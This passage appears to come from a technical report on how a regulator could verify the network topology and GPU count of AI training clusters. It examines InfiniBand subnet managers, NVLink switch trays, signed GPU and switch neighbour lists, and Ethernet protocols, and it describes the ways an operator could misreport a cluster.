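The file has to change whenever a technician replaces a part, or the manager would block the new one. Oracle therefore automated the process, from installation to the return of faulty hardware. Nvidia's guide makes the cloud provider responsible for recording every change.

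Other measures protect the manager itself. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand sites use one management key for the whole subnet. Oracle gives every switch and card its own key and changes the keys daily. It also runs its manager at the highest priority and sets a separate secret that any manager taking over must present.

Keys offer less protection if the manager fails, because InfiniBand lets a device drop its key protection when the manager doesn't respond within a set period. This allows a new manager to take over, but an attacker could also exploit it. Oracle prevents this with a feature that makes the card's firmware block subnet management packets from the customer's operating system. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before handing over the server, and the cards accept only signed firmware. On its Ethernet clusters, Oracle instead keeps each server off the network until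 the server has authenticated.

This seems a strong defence against a customer, who controls the server but can't touch the file, the manager or the factory records. It does little to guard against Oracle, which writes the file and can easily change it with Nvidia's tools. Nvidia's *OpenSM Static Topology Configuration REST API* describes how an administrator can generate the file from the current fabric, in which case it records whatever the operator had connected at the time. The administrator can then edit the file by hand and load it. Another command updates the file when hardware changes.

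Nvidia's sample files also give the neighbour's type as "Any" on every line, which seems to turn off the check for a card that falsely reports itself as a switch.

The factory records could be more useful to an outsider than the file. If the company that assembled the racks sent a regulator a signed list of GUIDs by switch port, the regulator could compare it with the subnet manager's map. Differences would show where the operator had made changes, which an inspector could then ask about. The list would not cover equipment from other suppliers, and a matching GUID would not prove that the original card is still in place.

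### UFM's checks

UFM has several features that resemble an audit. Nvidia's *IB Security Verification REST API* describes a check that reads the settings files of UFM and the subnet manager and, if asked, the partitions. It returns a list of errors, warnings and notes. In one sample error, a setting leaves the management keys unprotected, and the check recommends a stricter value. The documented output gives the source and description of each finding but has no signature. The check covers only settings and partitions, so a site could pass it regardless of how it was cabled.

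Other tools do examine the cabling. UFM can list links that have appeared, disappeared or changed since an administrator made the topology file. Nvidia's *NDT Plugin* describes an add-on that compares the fabric with the files Microsoft uses to describe its InfiniBand clusters. Nvidia's *InfiniBand Cable Validation* describes an experimental workflow that checks whether each device has the neighbours listed in the operator's planning database.

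In every case the reference is the operator's own record, which is the right choice for finding a misplaced cable. But a regulator would need to supply its own reference, or at least receive a signed copy of the operator's before the inspection.

### A signed statement from the manager

The subnet manager already writes out much of what a topology statement needs. Nvidia's release notes mention a database file, the SMDB, that contains the subnet's identifier, the manager's start time, a table of partitions for each port and a mark for ports that the manager can't reach. Since version 5.20, the file has also contained one of the fabric's secret keys, so it would need editing before an outsider saw it.

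For the toy cluster, a fuller statement might contain the following.

| Part | Content for the toy cluster | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Links | A1 to card 1, A2 to card 2, A3 to B3, B1 to card 3, B2 to card 4 | Replies to the manager |
| Empty ports | A4 and B4 | Port states from the switches |
| Live ports that the manager ignores | None | Port states and the topology file |
| Routers to other subnets | None | Replies to the manager |
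| Routes | Six addresses and a hash of both forwarding tables | The manager's calculation |
| Software | Hashes of the program, its libraries, its settings and the topology file | The server's startup and program log |
| Time | Verifier's random number and time of the last heavy sweep | Verifier and server clock |

The server would hash this table and put the hash in a quote from its own TPM, as described for switches. If the operator later deleted server 4 from the table, the table's hash would no longer match the one in the quote.

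An operator could hide server 4 more effectively by marking B's port 2 as "no-discover" in the topology file than by editing the finished list. Nvidia states that links missing from the file "will not be discovered or included in the OpenSM model", so the manager would produce a three-server map without any change to its program. Server 4 would lose its connection while the false file was in use, so the operator would restore the real file after signing. A request at a random time would make this harder, since the operator would have to interrupt training to answer it. The third row of the table would also help, because the switch should still report a live cable at port 2, though Nvidia's manager would probably need changes to record this.

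OpenSM's source code is public, so an operator could also compile a version that leaves out server 4. The altered program would have a different hash, but a verifier could detect this only if the manager's server records the programs it runs. The verifier would also need a list of approved versions for software that Nvidia updates often.

Measuring the subnet manager program isn't enough, because an unmodified manager can map a fabric that doesn't exist. Voltaire, an early InfiniBand company, published a simulator called ibsim that makes this possible by loading its own library in place of the connection to the real network card. The simulator reads the fabric from a text file, which developers can make from a snapshot of a real cluster and then edit. It is meant for testing, but an operator could use the same approach to have a genuine manager sign a map of an invented fabric. The program's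 hash would be correct, and only the log entry for the extra library would reveal the change. The verifier would therefore have to approve everything the server loads, including drivers.

Even that could fail if the operator moved the measured server to a small decoy network with three real servers on it, because the statement would then be true of the decoy rather than the real cluster. To detect this, the verifier would need evidence from the real cluster's switches.

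Finally, an operator could disguise a GPU server as a storage server without removing anything from the map. Suppose the verifier's inventory lists one GUID as the card of a storage server, which has no GPUs. If the operator gave that GUID to card 4, the map would still show four cards, but the verifier would count 24 GPUs instead of 32. The manager can't detect the change, and the static topology file wouldn't reveal it because the operator would update that too. To detect it, the verifier would need a signature from card 4, made with a key that the operator can't move to another card.

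A verifier could avoid the operator's server by connecting its own machine to the fabric and running its own sweep. Whether the devices would reply depends on how strictly they protect their management keys. According to Nvidia's guide, a device at protection level 0 replies to anyone and discloses its key. At level 1 it replies but hides the key, and at levels 2 and 3 it accepts no command without the key.

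Nvidia's *Infiniband Runbook*, written for sites with several customers, sets level 2, and UFM's check also recommends it. At level 2 the operator would have to give the inspector the keys, which also let their holder change a device's settings, so the operator would have a good reason to refuse. Level 1 would suit an inspector better, and Nvidia's manager has supported it together with per-device keys since version 5.23. An independent sweep removes the need to trust the operator's server, but the inspector would still depend on the devices' replies and would have to be sure which fabric the machine running the sweep was on.

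### What the switches can attest

InfiniBand switches could provide some of the missing evidence. The TPM commands shown earlier come from a manual that covers Nvidia's Q32xx and Q34xx switches, which use its Quantum-3 chip and run at 800 Gbit/s. A verifier could check the identity and startup software of these switches as described earlier. For older switches, a verifier would have to find out model by model whether the same evidence is available.

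The three registers that Nvidia documents and the exported log cover only startup, so they don't describe the cables. They would be the same whether the switch had 64 live links or none.

The registers may also omit the switching chip's firmware, the component that matters most for topology. On Nvidia's switches, this firmware normally answers the subnet manager's queries, and the company has sold models with no management computer. The documented registers cover the management computer's startup software and don't mention the chip's firmware. Nvidia may protect that firmware in other ways, but a valid quote is weaker evidence about the port states than it first appears.

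Still, switch quotes, in which switches A and B would sign their port states and forwarding tables, would make some of the operator's tricks harder. A decoy network would need genuine switches with the right serial numbers, and the real network would already be using those. If the operator deleted server 4 from the manager's statement, switch B's forwarding table would still contain a route to an address that the statement doesn't list. Removing that route would disconnect the server.

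Running the subnet manager on a switch would go further, because the computer that builds the map would then have a manufacturer's key and possibly tighter limits on its administrator. Nvidia documents its built-in manager for MLNX-OS, one of its switch operating systems, but documents quotes for another, NVOS. Even if one switch offered both, the built-in manager's limit of 2,048 nodes and missing features would rule it out as the main manager of a large cluster. It might work as a second observer that repeats the sweep and signs the result, but it would have to avoid taking control from the main manager.

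### Where one subnet ends

A subnet manager maps only its own subnet. Routers pass data between subnets but do not forward subnet management packets, so the map shows each router as a device at the edge and nothing beyond it.

Large clusters may need several subnets because addresses run out. Nvidia's release notes give 49,151 as the highest address a manager can take, which is also InfiniBand's limit for ordinary devices. The largest GB200 cluster that Oracle (2025) offered in June 2025 had 131,072 GPUs. If it ran on a single InfiniBand network with one port per GPU, it would need at least three subnets, even before counting switches. Recent versions of Nvidia's manager support adaptive routing across routers, so a subnet boundary no longer means that the machines on either side work separately.

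A verifier would therefore need a statement from every manager and a way to join the statements. It could join them at the routers if each router appeared in the statements of both subnets under identities that the manufacturer had certified as one device. The topology file doesn't yet support this, because its type field allows only switch, network card or "Any".

The boundary is also easy to move. O'Reilly's *Multiple Master SMs* describes how a single cable between two working subnets combines them into one, after which only one of their two managers stays in charge. An operator could remove such a cable before an inspection, obtain an accurate report on each of the two smaller subnets, and reconnect the cable afterwards. Operators can also have innocent reasons to keep parts of a network separate. Nvidia's merging tool, for example, lets an operator who is building a network in stages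 mark the ports at the edge as disabled or "no-discover" until the next part is ready. A verifier who found an ignored port could not conclude that the operator was hiding something, but would have reason to inspect the other end of the cable.

Two customers' clusters in one subnet can't exchange traffic if they are in different partitions, so an operator might report them as separate clusters. But the subnet manager can merge the partitions by changing its settings, without any recabling. A rule about which machines an operator could combine would therefore require the verifier to count the whole physical network. To check which machines actually work together, the verifier would also need the partition table and would have to recheck it for changes.

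A server with two network cards can also connect two subnets without a router. OpenSM attaches to one port and configures only the fabric connected to it, so each subnet's manager would list the server as an ordinary one and not detect the other card's network. Finding the link would require evidence from inside the server.

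## NVLink switch trays and their fabric manager

Nvidia adapted the subnet manager from its InfiniBand switches for its fourth generation of NVLink switches, according to its fabric manager guide (first issued in 2019, last revised in 2025). An InfiniBand subnet can hold tens of thousands of devices, and the operator chooses where it ends. NVLink domains are much smaller and come in a few fixed sizes, so a verifier can work out in advance how many GPUs and links a complete map should contain.

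### The rack and its map

A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. It also has nine switch trays, each with two NVLink switch chips, which Nvidia calls NVSwitches. During setup, Nvidia has operators confirm that every GPU has 18 active links to the switch trays, at 50 GB/s each. Each GPU has one link to each of the 18 switch chips, which makes 1,296 links in the rack. The links run through ready-made cable cartridges at the back of the rack, so technicians don't wire them one by one.

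An application called the NMX-Controller manages this network. It contains a subnet manager and a global fabric manager, according to Nvidia's document *NMX-Controller*. Nvidia's guide describes a similar pair on eight-GPU servers, where the subnet manager writes the switches' routing tables. The fabric manager there sets up routing on the GPUs and handles partitions, which are groups of GPUs. In the rack, the controller normally runs on one of the switch trays, so it doesn't need a separate server.

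Nvidia's *gRPC API* documents an interface through which other programs can query the controller. Its GetTopologyInfo call returns every GPU and switch the controller has discovered, with each one's identifier, location, health status and partitions. It also returns every port on each device, with the port's state and speed and the device and port at the other end. With invented identifiers, the two ends of one link might look like this.

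| Field | GPU's end | Switch's end |
|---|---|---|
| Device | GPU 0xA1 | NVSwitch 0xB7 |
| Location | Rack 1, slot 3 | Rack 1, slot 12 |
| Port type | GPU | Switch port facing a GPU |
| Port number | 5 | 31 |
| Device at the other end | 0xB7 | 0xA1 |
| Port at the other end | 31 | 5 |
| Speed | 400,000 Mbit/s | 400,000 Mbit/s |

A complete reply for one rack would contain 90 devices and list each of the 1,296 links twice. Its content is closer to a topology statement than that of the InfiniBand map, because it includes the GPUs themselves and the speed of each link. Oracle's InfiniBand list omits both.

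This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same program reports both ends of every link. In the toy cluster, comparing the two entries for the link between switches A and B was useful because each switch would have signed its own entry. Here, an operator who could alter the NMX-Controller could change both entries for a link at once. None of the documented replies has a field for a signature or for a verifier's random number.

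### Declared topology and wiring checks

The operator has to declare the layout in a setting called MNNVL_TOPOLOGY before the network will start. The setting takes one of five values, which describe 36 GPUs in one rack or 72 GPUs in one or two racks, with two or four GPUs per compute tray. The controller waits indefinitely until it has this value.

The controller compares the declared layout with what it discovers. Another call sorts the links into expected and active, expected but inactive, and undeclared. If an operator switched off one compute tray before an inspection to make the rack appear to have 68 GPUs, the tray's four GPUs would disappear from the list of discovered devices, but 72 expected links should show as inactive, four on each switch chip. An inspector could learn little from an empty port on an InfiniBand switch, since operators routinely leave some spare. In this rack,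 every inactive link needs an explanation, though the cause may just be a broken part.

The operator could instead declare a false layout, such as the 36-GPU layout for a rack with 72 GPUs. The documented configuration errors cover the number of racks and the cables between them, but not extra GPUs inside a rack. A verifier should therefore ignore the setting and take the rack's model from sales records or an inspection.

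When a domain spans two racks, the controller tells them apart by reading a 13-character serial number from one of the cable cartridges in each rack. The operator can supply a file that assigns a rack number to each serial number. The controller reports an error if it finds too few racks, too many, or a serial number that appears twice in the file. Without this file, the controller waits for a set time and then numbers the racks itself.

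Trunk links, which connect the two racks, run through sockets on the front of the switch trays, where a technician can plug a cable into the wrong place. If the controller finds a miswired trunk link, it marks the network as degraded and can list which connections are wrong. The GPUs keep working with limited capability until someone fixes the cabling.

As with UFM's cabling checks, the operator controls the reference, which here is the declared layout and the rack numbering. The same interface has calls that replace the configuration files or reset the controller to its factory state. The serial number is somewhat better evidence, since the controller reads it from hardware. But it has no documented signature, and it belongs to a cable cartridge, so moving the cartridge to another rack would probably move the serial number too.

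As on InfiniBand, an operator could report two partitions, here 36 GPUs each, as separate systems and merge them later. But GetTopologyInfo reports physical links as well as partitions, so the map would still show all 72 GPUs attached to the same switches.

### What a switch tray signs

Attestation of the switch tray is separate from the controller and mostly uses SPDM, a standard protocol by which a component returns its certificates and signed measurements. Nvidia lists five components that answer SPDM requests on a GB200 switch tray: the management controller (a small computer for remote administration), a programmable chip, the main processor, and the two NVSwitches. Each has a security chip beside it that holds a key and signs hashes of the firmware in the component's flash memory. A TPM also signs the usual startup registers, which cover some firmware settings and the boot loaders of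 NVOS, the tray's operating system.

None of these measurements covers a link or a neighbour, so they would be the same with no cables attached, as would the registers on the InfiniBand switches.

The tray does improve on the InfiniBand switches in one way, because a verifier can check the firmware stored for each switching chip.

The NMX-Controller, the software that compiles the map, has no such coverage because it starts after the operating system, and the documented measurements stop at startup. The startup evidence also has gaps. Nvidia's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists registers 0 to 7 but provides reference values only for registers 0 and 7, so there is none for register 4, which records the boot loaders. A verifier could still compare register 4 across the nine trays of a rack, which would normally run the same release, but an operator who altered all nine in the same way would pass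 this check.

An outsider also needs the operator's cooperation to get this evidence, because the management controller and NVOS both require a login. Either one can provide the SPDM measurements, but only NVOS provides the TPM quote. The verifier has to supply its own random number, because the management controller otherwise generates one. An administrator can also request a TPM quote over any number, so even if the controller's map were hashed into a quote, the operator could obtain a genuine quote over a false map, as with the other switches described earlier.

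Another weakness is that the verifier receives five separately signed SPDM replies, each with its own certificates, and the documentation describes nothing in them that ties the components to one tray. If an operator could intercept the request meant for the second NVSwitch and forward it to a tray in another building, the reply would still have a valid signature, a correct random number and approved firmware.

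### Signed neighbour lists on H100 servers

Nvidia already has a tool that checks GPUs and switches together on an older product, servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and four NVSwitches. Nvidia built the tool to protect customers' data, and it is the nearest existing case of a signed topology.

The tool belongs to Nvidia's confidential computing products. Confidential computing encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine with keys that the server's owner doesn't have, so the owner can't read or alter it. Nvidia extends this protection to the GPUs, but data sent between GPUs over NVLink passes through switches outside the protected area. Nvidia's *Protected PCIE Verifier* explains that in the ordinary confidential mode, GPUs have to encrypt everything they send over NVLink and decrypt everything they receive, which slows some workloads.

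Protected PCIe mode avoids this overhead by sending NVLink data unencrypted. According to Nvidia's announcement, the mode protects eight GPUs and four switches within one confidential virtual machine. The customer therefore has to trust the switches, and needs evidence that they are genuine and that the server's own GPUs are attached to them.

Each GPU can supply part of that evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes a secret that the factory fuses into every GPU. The GPU derives the key that signs its attestation reports from this secret and measurements of its firmware, so a GPU with different firmware would sign with a different key. Five certificates link that key to Nvidia's root. The signed report contains the measurements and other data that identifies the firmware and driver.

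The block can also list the switches the GPU connects to. The verifier code in Nvidia's public nvtrust repository reads these switch identifiers from the GPU's signed reply. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the verifier's results, has a field for them. Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* has two matching fields, one for the switch's own identifier and one for the identifiers of the GPUs it connects to. Nvidia calls all of these identifiers PDIs.

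For a server with switches W, X, Y and Z, the twelve signed reports would contain the following.

| Signer | Own PDI in the documented results | PDIs of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight GPUs | None | W, X, Y, Z |
| Switch W | W | Eight GPUs |
| Switch X | X | Eight GPUs |
| Switch Y | Y | Eight GPUs |
| Switch Z | Z | Eight GPUs |

Nvidia's *Architecture* page for the verifier gives the order of the checks, which in outline is as follows.

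1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is in the right mode.
2. It collects a signed report from every GPU and checks the reports, either on the server or through Nvidia's remote attestation service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. If the switches pass, it checks that the devices "are securely connected in the expected configuration".
5. It sets the GPUs to a ready state and shows the results.

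In Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool finds eight GPUs and four switches, uses one random number for the GPUs and another for the switches, and reports a separate result for the "Topology checks" stage.

Nvidia's documentation mentions the topology check but doesn't give its exact rule. The check almost certainly uses the PDIs, since they have little other use in these reports. They allow a strong comparison in one direction, from GPUs to switches. All eight GPUs should list the same four switch PDIs, and these should match the PDIs in the switches' own signed reports.

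The comparison is looser in the other direction. The four switches should all list the same eight GPUs, but the documented GPU results have no field for a GPU's own PDI. A verifier using those results could confirm that the switches agree and list the right number of GPUs, but might not be able to match each listed GPU to a particular GPU report. If Nvidia added the GPU's own PDI to the results, the verifier could match every GPU-switch pair in both directions.

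The comparison would catch an operator who swapped one component. If the operator answered for switch Z with a genuine switch, V, from another server, V would sign its own PDI, but all eight GPUs would still list Z. If the operator relayed GPU 8's challenge to a GPU in another server, that GPU would list the other server's four switches, and the lists would no longer agree. Each device might pass on its own, with a valid certificate and approved firmware, and only the neighbour lists would reveal the swap.

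The check shows that the components belong to the same server but not which server that is, so it would not catch an operator who relayed all twelve challenges to another complete server. The twelve reports would still be consistent with one another. A verifier who challenged every server at about the same time could notice the same PDIs appearing twice, so an operator could not present one real server as two.

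The lists are also less detailed than a topology statement. According to Nvidia's fabric manager guide, an H100 has four links to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. A GPU's report would list the same four switches however the links were divided, without port numbers, link counts or speeds. Both fields are optional in the current version of the results and absent from the previous one, so a regulator would have to require them and treat a missing list as a failure.

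The reliability of the signed lists also depends on how a GPU obtains a switch's PDI, which Nvidia's pages on the verifier don't explain. If the GPU's firmware reads the PDI over the NVLink connection, the list records a value that the GPU obtained directly, but if the driver or the fabric manager on the server supplies it, the GPU is signing a value from software that the operator might control. A regulator would need an answer from Nvidia, or an independent test with an altered driver, before relying on the lists.

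On these servers, the lists can't reveal a larger cluster because the H100 generation can't join two sets of eight GPUs over NVLink. An accurate GPU count is therefore always eight. The method is still interesting because it shows that GPUs and switches can sign statements about each other and that software outside the devices can compare them. It also isn't limited to Nvidia's own tool, since Google Cloud's attestation interface accepts the GPU and switch reports together for this mode.

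The method would suit the NVL72 rack well. Each of the 72 GPUs would sign a list of 18 switch chips, and each switch chip would sign a list of 72 GPUs. Because every GPU has exactly one link to every switch chip, the lists would describe all 1,296 links and omit only the port numbers. But Nvidia's release notes describe Protected PCIe for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The documented evidence from the newer GB200 switch tray covers only firmware and startup settings, so it includes less about the switch's neighbours than the older switch's evidence does.

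### Encrypted links and the Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia again encrypts NVLink traffic on the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers in which data stays encrypted on the links between GPUs. A remote customer checks a quote from the server's processor and an attestation report from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after those checks succeed. The paper's description of this process includes no report from a switch.

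This is an improvement for customers. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose unencrypted NVLink data, though it adds that equipment for reading the signals may be hard to obtain. With encryption, customers have less need to trust the switches, which removes the main commercial reason for switches to sign lists of their neighbours. A regulator therefore can't assume that Nvidia will extend the H100 method to newer products.

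Encryption could also provide evidence, because two GPUs can exchange encrypted data only if they share a key. If each GPU signed a list of the GPUs with which it had set up keys, a verifier would learn which of them could work together over NVLink, even if a switch misreported its ports. This would be a version of the encrypted links that O'Gara and colleagues propose. The documented GPU results contain no such list. The closest item is a flag in the signed block that shows whether the GPU is set up to work alone, with other GPUs, or in Protected PCIe mode. Nvidia's code rejects a server that mixes the single-GPU and multi-GPU settings.

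Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing beyond one server. It has 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and sixth-generation NVLink switches, and Nvidia says it is in full production. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that the rack encrypts data on every bus, including the whole NVLink domain. An Nvidia executive told CRN Asia that the rack was the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter.

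A protected area of this size makes it harder to establish which devices are inside it. On the H100 server, one virtual machine controls all twelve devices and can query each one. In the rack, the GPUs are spread over many servers, so no single server can query them all directly. Some program has to gather reports from every server and switch tray and establish that they come from the same rack.

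Two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), described this problem in the June announcement of a talk at a confidential computing conference. They wrote that it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitches "as a unified trusted system". They said the industry still has to solve several difficulties, including how to bind separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a substitution attack, the operator replaces a component with another that may be genuine, like switch V in the example above.

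The announcement identifies the problem but gives no method for solving it. It is still useful evidence for a regulator that Nvidia, which makes the chips, the switches and the attestation software, did not regard the binding of components as settled in mid-2026. The difficulty also extends beyond Nvidia's products. Nertney and Gilson mention inconsistent implementations across suppliers and gaps in the standards for attestation policies, both of which would affect an inspector checking equipment from several companies.

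They also mention out-of-band attestation, in which the verifier reaches a device through a management connection instead of the customer's software. This would let a regulator query a rack without running a program inside a customer's virtual machine. However, the operator normally runs the management network too, so out-of-band access makes the evidence easier to collect but does not by itself prevent a relay.

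A design that prevented substitution would also depend on which chip holds the signing key. On the GB200 tray, the key used to attest an NVSwitch's firmware is in a separate chip beside it. If the sixth-generation switch is built the same way, the signature comes from a chip with no NVLink ports. A statement about the switch's neighbours would be stronger if the switch chip signed it with its own key, because the cables connect to that chip.

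### One rack and the links beyond it

If Nvidia carried the H100 lists over to the NVL72 and the open questions had reassuring answers, a verifier could establish that 72 genuine GPUs were on one NVLink domain at the time of the check. It could also rule out any others, because each switch chip has 72 ports and one link from each of the 72 GPUs fills them all. A cap on cluster size would require this kind of complete list, which is far easier to obtain here than on a network whose operator can add another switch.

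The result would also show that the 72 GPUs are close together, because they share a domain whose cable cartridges run only within the rack. The verifier still would not know where the rack was, or whether the operator had relayed the whole set of challenges to a different rack.

NVLink evidence extends past a single rack only in a two-rack domain, where the controller's map includes the trunk links and signed lists from the switches could confirm them. The documented layouts stop at 72 GPUs in total, which a single rack can also hold. The controller's replies also show which switch trays can have trunk links. If a certificate confirmed that the trays were a model that cannot have them, a verifier could rule out a hidden NVLink connection to a neighbouring rack.

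Training clusters are much larger than this. Each GPU in a GB200 rack performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 40,000 GPUs, or some 556 racks. An operator with 600 racks could submit a true and complete NVLink statement for each one without showing whether the racks were joined to one another, because the links between racks run through network cards in the compute trays, and the NVLink switches have no connection to those cards.

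Nvidia relies on a different source for the wider view. Its *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* sets out an interface through which a data center should describe its NVLink, front-end and back-end networks, so that schedulers can place jobs on machines with fast connections between them.

To combine a rack's statement with one from the scale-out network, a verifier would need to know which network cards belong to which compute trays. Signed NVLink lists could establish which GPUs share a domain, but the verifier would still rely on the operator's inventory to place the cards, unless a component inside the server signed a statement covering both the card and the GPUs.

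## Ethernet fabrics and their controllers

Many AI clusters connect their racks with Ethernet, the technology used in ordinary office networks. A verifier can get a map of an InfiniBand network from its subnet manager, but an Ethernet network can run for years without any program that holds a complete map. Each switch records its own neighbours, and a separate program called a controller may or may not collect those records.

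### Why Ethernet needs no subnet manager

An Ethernet card comes from the factory with a 48-bit identifier, its MAC address, whereas an InfiniBand card has no address until the subnet manager assigns one. A basic Ethernet switch works out where to send traffic by noting which MAC addresses appear on which port. In larger networks the switches also exchange routes. Slides from the storage industry association SNIA (2025) list central control as a feature of InfiniBand and a distributed architecture as a feature of Ethernet.

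The routing protocol determines how much of the map each switch holds. Large data centers often use BGP, the protocol internet providers use to exchange routes. In the toy cluster, switch B would advertise to switch A that it can reach servers 3 and 4, and A would send traffic for those servers out of port 3. The advertisement would not include which of B's ports the servers use. Under OSPF, another common protocol, every switch sends its list of links to all the others, so each holds the same map. A verifier could compare the copies, but they would all come from the same unsigned lists.

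Switches identify their immediate neighbours with the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), the IEEE standard 802.1AB. Each port regularly sends a message with the device's name, the port's name and optional details such as a management address, and the neighbour stores it. Ordinary switches don't forward these messages, so a stored message should describe the device and port at the other end of the cable.

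A program can query every device and join their LLDP entries into a map. OPC Foundation's *Topology Discovery*, part of a standard for industrial automation, defines such a program, which derives the physical topology for an engineer. The foundation's companion page, *IEEE 802.1AB (LLDP)*, has a switch keep what it announces about itself in one table and what it receives from its peers in another. A collector can therefore compare a switch's own description of a port with the description its peer received.

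LLDP messages are not signed. An administrator of server 4 could make it announce itself as a storage server or turn off its announcements. If the announcements were off, switch B would show a live port with no neighbour. A device that forwards LLDP messages could also sit between A and B, and each switch would then list the other as its direct neighbour. A topology statement based on LLDP therefore needs to include each port's physical state as well as its neighbour's name, and the verifier should treat a live port without a neighbour as unexplained.

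InfiniBand's routes depend on its map of the network, and this limits how wrong the map can be. Ethernet switches normally forward traffic without consulting their LLDP entries, so a training run could continue at full speed even if every entry were false.

### Two ways to assemble the map

In one common arrangement, the operator maps the network itself. SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, runs on hardware from many makers, including Nvidia's Spectrum Ethernet switches. Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2* (2026), an industry group's standard for adapting Ethernet to AI, describes such switches as having at least one port on a separate management network, where controllers and data collectors connect. On a SONiC network, the operator would run a collector there, read each switch's LLDP table and store the combined map in its own database.

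A verifier can read SONiC's source code, which is an advantage over a closed system. But the operator administers the switches, controls the collector and can compile its own version of SONiC, as it can with OpenSM. An operator that does so may be the only party that can supply a reference value for that build.

Cisco's Hyperfabric keeps the network map in the cloud service that manages the switches. An administrator designs the network there, in what Cisco calls a blueprint, and assigns particular switches to it.

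1. The existing switch finds its new neighbour through LLDP.
2. It checks a certificate whose key is in the new switch's security chip.
3. It forwards the new switch's traffic to the cloud service and nowhere else.
4. The cloud service checks the switch and sends it a configuration if the blueprint includes it.
5. The two switches start exchanging routes over BGP, using a shared secret that only the cloud service supplies.

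The switches report their port states and LLDP neighbours to Cisco's cloud service. The resulting map is therefore stored outside the operator's premises, and it comes from switches whose software the operator can't change. Cisco offers read-only accounts and access tokens that last up to 24 months. An operator could give a regulator one of these to read the map directly from Cisco.

Such an account would cover only one customer organisation, because the service keeps organisations' data apart. An operator could leave out networks that belong to a second organisation or use switches outside Hyperfabric. Cisco describes the certificate check for switches, but servers seem to appear in the map under whatever LLDP name they announce. The network keeps running when it loses contact with the cloud. New switches couldn't join during that time, but technicians could move servers between ports that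 were already configured, so a verifier should treat a gap in the reports as a reason for an inspection.

### Planes and the front-end network

An InfiniBand fabric manager's map ends at the edge of its subnet, but Ethernet has no equivalent boundary. The same protocols run in the back-end network, the front-end network and the links between sites, so an Ethernet controller's map covers only the switches the operator has added to it.

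A map of one network could miss another that serves the same GPUs, as in Nvidia's design for GB300 racks on Spectrum switches. According to Nvidia's *Networking Physical Topologies*, each GPU has an 800 Gbit/s network card, split into two 400 Gbit/s links. The links go to different switches in two separate networks, called planes, and each plane scales to 1,024 links. No cable joins the planes. The card divides its traffic between them and shifts it to one if the other fails.

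An operator could build the first plane as two separate halves of 512 GPUs and the second as a single network for all 1,024. A complete and accurate map of the first plane would then show two clusters, even though the second plane joins them at 400 Gbit/s. To catch this, the verifier would have to know that each card uses two links and demand a map of both planes.

A statement that covered only the back-end network would have left out front-end links that counted under the 2023 executive order. The Ultra Ethernet specification lists front-end links at speeds of up to 100 Gbit/s in typical data centers of 2024. In Nvidia's GB300 design, each compute tray has two 400 Gbit/s ports on the storage and management network and is allowed up to 40 GB/s (320 Gbit/s) of storage traffic. That is a tenth of what the network cards of the tray's four GPUs can send, but well above the order's threshold.

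### Evidence about the device at the other end

LLDP records what a neighbour calls itself. Three other IEEE standards could give a verifier better evidence.

802.1X controls admission to a network port. The switch keeps the port closed to everything except the authentication exchange. A program on the server presents a credential, the switch passes it to an authentication server, and the switch opens the port if the authentication server approves.

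Oracle uses 802.1X to authenticate servers on its RoCE clusters, in which servers write directly to one another's memory over Ethernet. Red Hat's *Configuring Infiniband interfaces for RoCE on Oracle OCI bare metal shapes* explains that a customer first creates the server inside a named cluster and then runs Oracle's authentication tool. Oracle's *Enabling GPU metrics with the OCA HPC plugin* tells customers to check that each of the server's RDMA network interfaces has its own copy of wpa_supplicant, the usual Linux program for 802.1X. Once the server passes authentication, the switch port takes the settings of the cluster to which Oracle assigned the server. The authentication system sits outside the back-end network, and the switches keep customers separate, so Oracle doesn't have to trust software on a customer's server.

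Oracle doesn't publish a topology statement from this process, but its records could be used to make one. Switch A's row for port 1 could show which credential opened the port, when, and for which cluster. However, Red Hat's installation steps include general-purpose cryptography packages, which suggests that software on the server handles the credential. If so, an administrator might be able to copy it to another machine. The operator also runs the authentication server, so it could approve any server under any name. The records would therefore give a regulator only weak evidence about Oracle itself, as Oracle's InfiniBand controls do.

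802.1AR defines a certificate that the manufacturer installs in a device, with the secret key in protected hardware, so the operator does not choose the device's name. The identity key in RFC 9683 follows this standard, and Cisco's check of a new neighbour uses the same idea. If card 1 presented such a certificate during the 802.1X exchange, switch A could record the card's maker and serial number. However, according to an IETF draft on attestation, proof of a peer's identity gives no assurance about its state.

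802.1X on its own also checks a device only when the port opens. An operator could let card 1 authenticate, then put a small switch between the card and the port and send another server's traffic through it. MACsec, the standard 802.1AE, prevents this. The devices at the two ends of a link share a secret key, use it to add a code to every packet, and drop any packet whose code is wrong. The small switch could then only pass packets along unchanged.

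The value of MACsec to a verifier depends on where the key came from. If administrators type the same key into both devices, the operator can put that key in any other device too. The devices can instead derive the key from the 802.1X exchange, and if that exchange used factory certificates, every packet on the link would come from a device whose serial number the switch had checked. Either way, the two ends share the key, so the traffic would prove no more to an outsider than InfiniBand's keys do. To give an outsider evidence, the switch would have to sign a description of the session.

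The row for port 1 of switch A would gain the following from each standard.

| Standard | What switch A could record | What the record depends on |
|---|---|---|
| LLDP | The neighbour calls itself card 1 | The neighbour's own message |
| 802.1X | A credential opened the port at a stated time, for a stated cluster | The operator's authentication server and the safety of the credential |
| 802.1AR | The neighbour holds the key for a certain maker and serial number | The maker's certificate and the hardware that holds the key |
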